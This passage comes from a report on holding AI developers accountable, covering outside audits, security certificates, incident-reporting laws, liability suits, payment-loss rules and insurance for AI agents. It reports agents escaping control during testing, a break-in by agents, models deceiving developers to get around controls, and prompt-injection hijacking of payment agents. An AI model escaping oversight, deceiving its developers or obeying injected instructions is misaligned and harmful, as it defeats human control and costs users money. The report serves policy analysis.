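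Such a body could choose its own questions, which would remove the main weakness of the METR and Redwood investigation. But it might be slow. Air-accident investigations often take a year or more, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model several times. Quick investigations by invitation would still help establish the basic facts. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new weaknesses. That work covered some of what the July agreement with OpenAI had excluded.

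### Voluntary or compulsory

On September 18, 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. They want outside evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff, editorial control, and protection from retaliation, including secure funding even if their findings are unflattering. Under their conditions, companies could remove information only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as privacy, security or trade secrets. OpenAI had a much broader right to remove any non-public information from METR's report.

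Several signatories run organizations that evaluate AI, so they could gain work from these proposals. But the conditions would also bar those organizations from having other significant business with the companies they examine.

AI companies have accepted independent checks in principle. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerages regulate themselves under government supervision. On September 29, President Trump announced that industry leaders had agreed to third-party safety assessments as part of a voluntary deal in place of new federal rules.

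Two weeks earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had argued in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that voluntary transparency would not be enough. The coalition called for compulsory, independent audits because companies can decide what their own commitments cover. The strongest argument for making audits compulsory is that a company can withdraw from a voluntary scheme just when an audit would reveal the most. But compulsory audits could still be uninformative if the companies chose and paid the auditors, as in Gujarat.

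The public seems to favor mandatory independent checks. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 Americans in late September, and a vast majority supported making AI companies meet independent safety benchmarks even if this slowed development (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds*, 2026). On a less demanding question, 91% said it was important for the country to establish guardrails. But 69% also said it was important to stay ahead of China, and the results don't show which they would choose if the two conflicted. Support for outside checks is consistent with Americans trusting independent experts more than AI companies. It also fits Slovic's finding that trust in a nuclear plant's managers rose strongly only when outsiders had the power to close the plant.

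### Security certificates and levels

AI companies already hold certificates for ordinary information security. Business customers often ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, privacy and other matters. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is a newer one for managing AI.

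These certificates are useful evidence that a company manages passwords, backups and suppliers in an orderly way, but they don't measure how often its agent pays the wrong bill or whether its test environments can keep a model from escaping. Companies also usually share full SOC 2 reports only under a confidentiality agreement, so households learn little more than that a report exists.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), sets out a more demanding scale for protecting model weights from theft. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels, each by the strength of the attackers it should be able to stop.

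| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
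| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The researchers thought that level 5 was not yet achievable. Their scale is specific enough to test, since auditors could hire ten experienced attackers and see whether they got in. But it describes attackers in terms of human labor, which AI has made much cheaper. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours, so a defense that would have held against a small team in 2024 may not hold now.

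A high level would also leave much of a customer's risk in place, because a company can protect its model weights extremely well and its customers' records much less well. Cathedral reached Anthropic's internal messages and some customers' details, but not the model weights.

### Whether certificates earn the trust they create

Experiments suggest that certificates can raise trust in AI, though not reliably. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a label increased both their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews, people said a label could ease their worries about data but not all their worries about performance. *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, except among people who trusted the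 issuer. A seal from a body set up by AI companies might therefore do little for people who already distrust the industry.

In both studies, people responded to described or imagined systems, so the researchers could not test whether the extra trust was deserved. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2011) tested this for websites. Sites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, so visitors had reason to trust a site less if it displayed the seal. Edelman attributes this to the lax standard and to dubious sites having the most to gain from a seal. A stricter program run by the Better Business Bureau did not have this problem.

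Even strict certification can fail. American regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Passengers had relied on a system with an excellent record, and most had no way of knowing that certification had become less independent.

AI certificates carry an additional risk because the product changes so quickly. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. A certificate for an agent, like a track record, should therefore name the model version and permissions tested, and it should also have an expiry date. The risk of false assurance is a reason to make audits stricter and clearer about what they cover, because without audits people would have to rely on companies' own descriptions.

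### What companies must disclose

No reporting law now in force gives customers a full account of an AI company's failures. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The law firm Jenner & Block calls it the nation's first law regulating developers of frontier models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

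| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | State officials | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

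SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting incidents. It covers loss of control of a model only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was physically hurt in the Hugging Face break-in. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could therefore argue that the law did not require it to report the break-in. The code of practice that accompanies the EU law is broader and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, although it is less clear how the code applies to a research model that a company never plans to release.

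These reports also go to officials, who may keep them confidential. California will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did in August. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53 basically asks a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. That is a low standard, but a company that makes a false statement about safety risks penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

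The law gives customers a better chance of hearing about a leak of their own data than about an agent that escaped from a test. California requires companies to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach of certain personal data, such as bank details with a password. European companies must report most breaches of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours and tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

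### Who is responsible for what an AI does

A company that puts a chatbot on its website can be liable for what the chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

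Moffatt v. Air Canada is an important early example, but it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts, and it concerned a company's own chatbot misinforming a customer. A household that uses an AI agent to buy a plane ticket is closer to Air Canada's position than to Moffatt's, because the agent acts for the household. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a binding contract for its user even if no person reviewed the terms. If the agent books the wrong date, the airline can usually keep the money.

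The user could then try to recover the loss from the developer, but developers' terms make this difficult. In 2025, OpenAI's US consumer terms limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of a $6,000 loss. Anthropic's terms set a similar limit based on six months of payments. Courts do not always enforce such limits, and European consumer law can override them, but few people would sue over a few hundred dollars.

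Governments can sue where individual customers would not. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models in a flawed environment, without proper oversight, when it knew they were dangerous. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's statements about its safeguards misled the public, which would breach the state's Unfair Competition Law. He claims that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights the whole community shares.

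OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, even subpoenas do not guarantee investigators quick access to internal information. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singled the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had been transparent and would keep working with the attorney general (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on these claims.

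The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The state may count violations differently, for example by the number of customers misled. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. For the public, the most valuable results might be a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models and the evidence that would come out at trial.

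Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's risks to public safety. The state's claims include negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, 2026). To prove negligence, Florida must show that OpenAI was careless, but strict liability can apply to a defective product even if its maker took care. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot counts as a product for this purpose.

New EU rules will apply strict product liability to software put on the market after December 9, 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and destroyed personal files, but not purely financial losses, so they would not help a household whose agent paid the wrong account.

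### Wrong payments and the lesson of card fraud

Americans have strong protection against thieves but much less against mistakes by someone they have authorized. A bank customer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of discovering the loss can lose at most $50 from unauthorized transfers. The limit rises to $500 after that, and customers who ignore their statements for more than 60 days can lose more. But a transfer by someone the customer gave access to the account does not count as unauthorized unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Banks can therefore refuse refunds to customers who share a password with an agent.

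| What went wrong | Who would probably bear the loss in the United States |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen credit card | The card issuer or the shop, except for the first $50 |
| An agent with a bank login pays the wrong account | The customer, unless the recipient returns the money |
| An attacker hijacks the agent and sends money | Unsettled |
| A user approves the wrong purchase | The customer, unless the shop accepts a return |
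| A shop's chatbot misinforms a customer | The shop, if the court reasons as in *Moffatt* |

The third case is unsettled because regulators wrote the rules for people. A transfer is unauthorized if a thief obtained access from the customer by fraud. In a prompt injection attack, however, the thief tricks the customer's agent and may never obtain the password. A bank could argue that the customer's own agent made the payment.

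The history of bank cards suggests that the rule about who pays for losses also affects how many losses occur. *Why Information Security Is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares how countries handled disputes over cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and suffered waves of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had less fraud. Other differences between the countries may have contributed, but the explanation makes sense. Making the bank pay puts the cost on the party that can reduce it, since only the bank can improve its cash machines.

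Developers can reduce the risk from agents by training models to resist attacks, banks by delaying payments to new recipients, and users by setting sensible limits. One reasonable way to divide losses is for the developer to pay when an agent ignores an instruction or falls for an attack, and for the user to pay when the agent correctly follows a bad instruction. In Britain, customers don't always bear the whole loss from a payment they authorized. Since October 2024, when a fraudster tricks a customer into making certain bank transfers, the sending and receiving banks usually share the cost of a refund of up to £85,000.

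Splitting losses this way requires a record of what the user asked for, since a customer who regrets a purchase could blame the agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, provides digitally signed records of the user's instructions and the purchase. Banks and card networks can also fund refunds from the fee they earn on each purchase, a source of money that AI subscriptions lack.

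A refund guarantee can make a less reliable agent worth using. For the $10 errand on which a failure costs $500, a user who could easily get 90% of the loss back would lose only $50, and the break-even success rate would fall from 98% to 83%. Someone else would have to pay the other $450 and recover it through fees, so the guarantee benefits society only if that party can prevent losses or spread them more cheaply than the user can.

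### How insurers would price an agent

An insurer sets a premium by estimating the expected loss, which is the chance of a failure multiplied by its average cost, then adding its expenses and a margin for uncertainty. Suppose a household gives an agent 500 tasks a year and one task in 10,000 ends in a $5,000 loss. The expected loss is $250 a year. If the failure rate were one in a million, the expected loss would be $2.50 a year.

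A good track record would therefore make cover much cheaper. By the rule of three, a cautious insurer would want about 30,000 independent tasks without a loss before pricing for one loss in 10,000 tasks, and about three million before pricing for one in a million. The insurer would also want audits, because a developer that counts its own failures has an incentive to undercount them. Fortune (2026) published a commentary in August arguing that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risk, and that independent verification under the proposed FRONTIER Act could provide one.

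Insurers worry most about many failures happening at once. If 100,000 customers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000 in a year, and their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims costing $500,000 in total, and rarely many more claims than that. If all the customers use the same model, and a flaw in it causes every one of them to lose $5,000 once in 1,000 years, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer owes $500 million in the year it happens. It would have to hold enormous reserves, limit the total it pays or refuse the business.

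Some insurers have begun to exclude the risk. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought American regulators' permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers cover hurricanes, which also cause many losses at once, but they have a century of weather records to help them set prices and no comparable record for AI.

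Some insurers sell specialized AI cover, mostly to businesses. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines a standard for agents with audits and insurance. This could encourage honest auditing, since an insurer that passes a bad agent has to pay for the agent's failures. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI from policies, so that companies know whether they are covered.

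Insurance can also make people careless, because a fully insured developer has less reason to fix faults and a fully insured user has less reason to check payments. Insurers usually respond by making the customer bear part of the loss and charging more after a claim. They could also require a spending cap or a delay on large transfers, much as home insurers may require good locks.

Compensation works well for a wrong payment but poorly for some other failures. If an agent sends a person's medical records to their employer, money can't make the records private again. If it misses the deadline to appeal a refused operation, compensation may arrive after the patient's health has worsened. An agent developer may also be unable to pay if one fault harms millions of customers. For tasks like these, even generous compensation should do little to lower the reliability that people require before letting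 an agent act alone.
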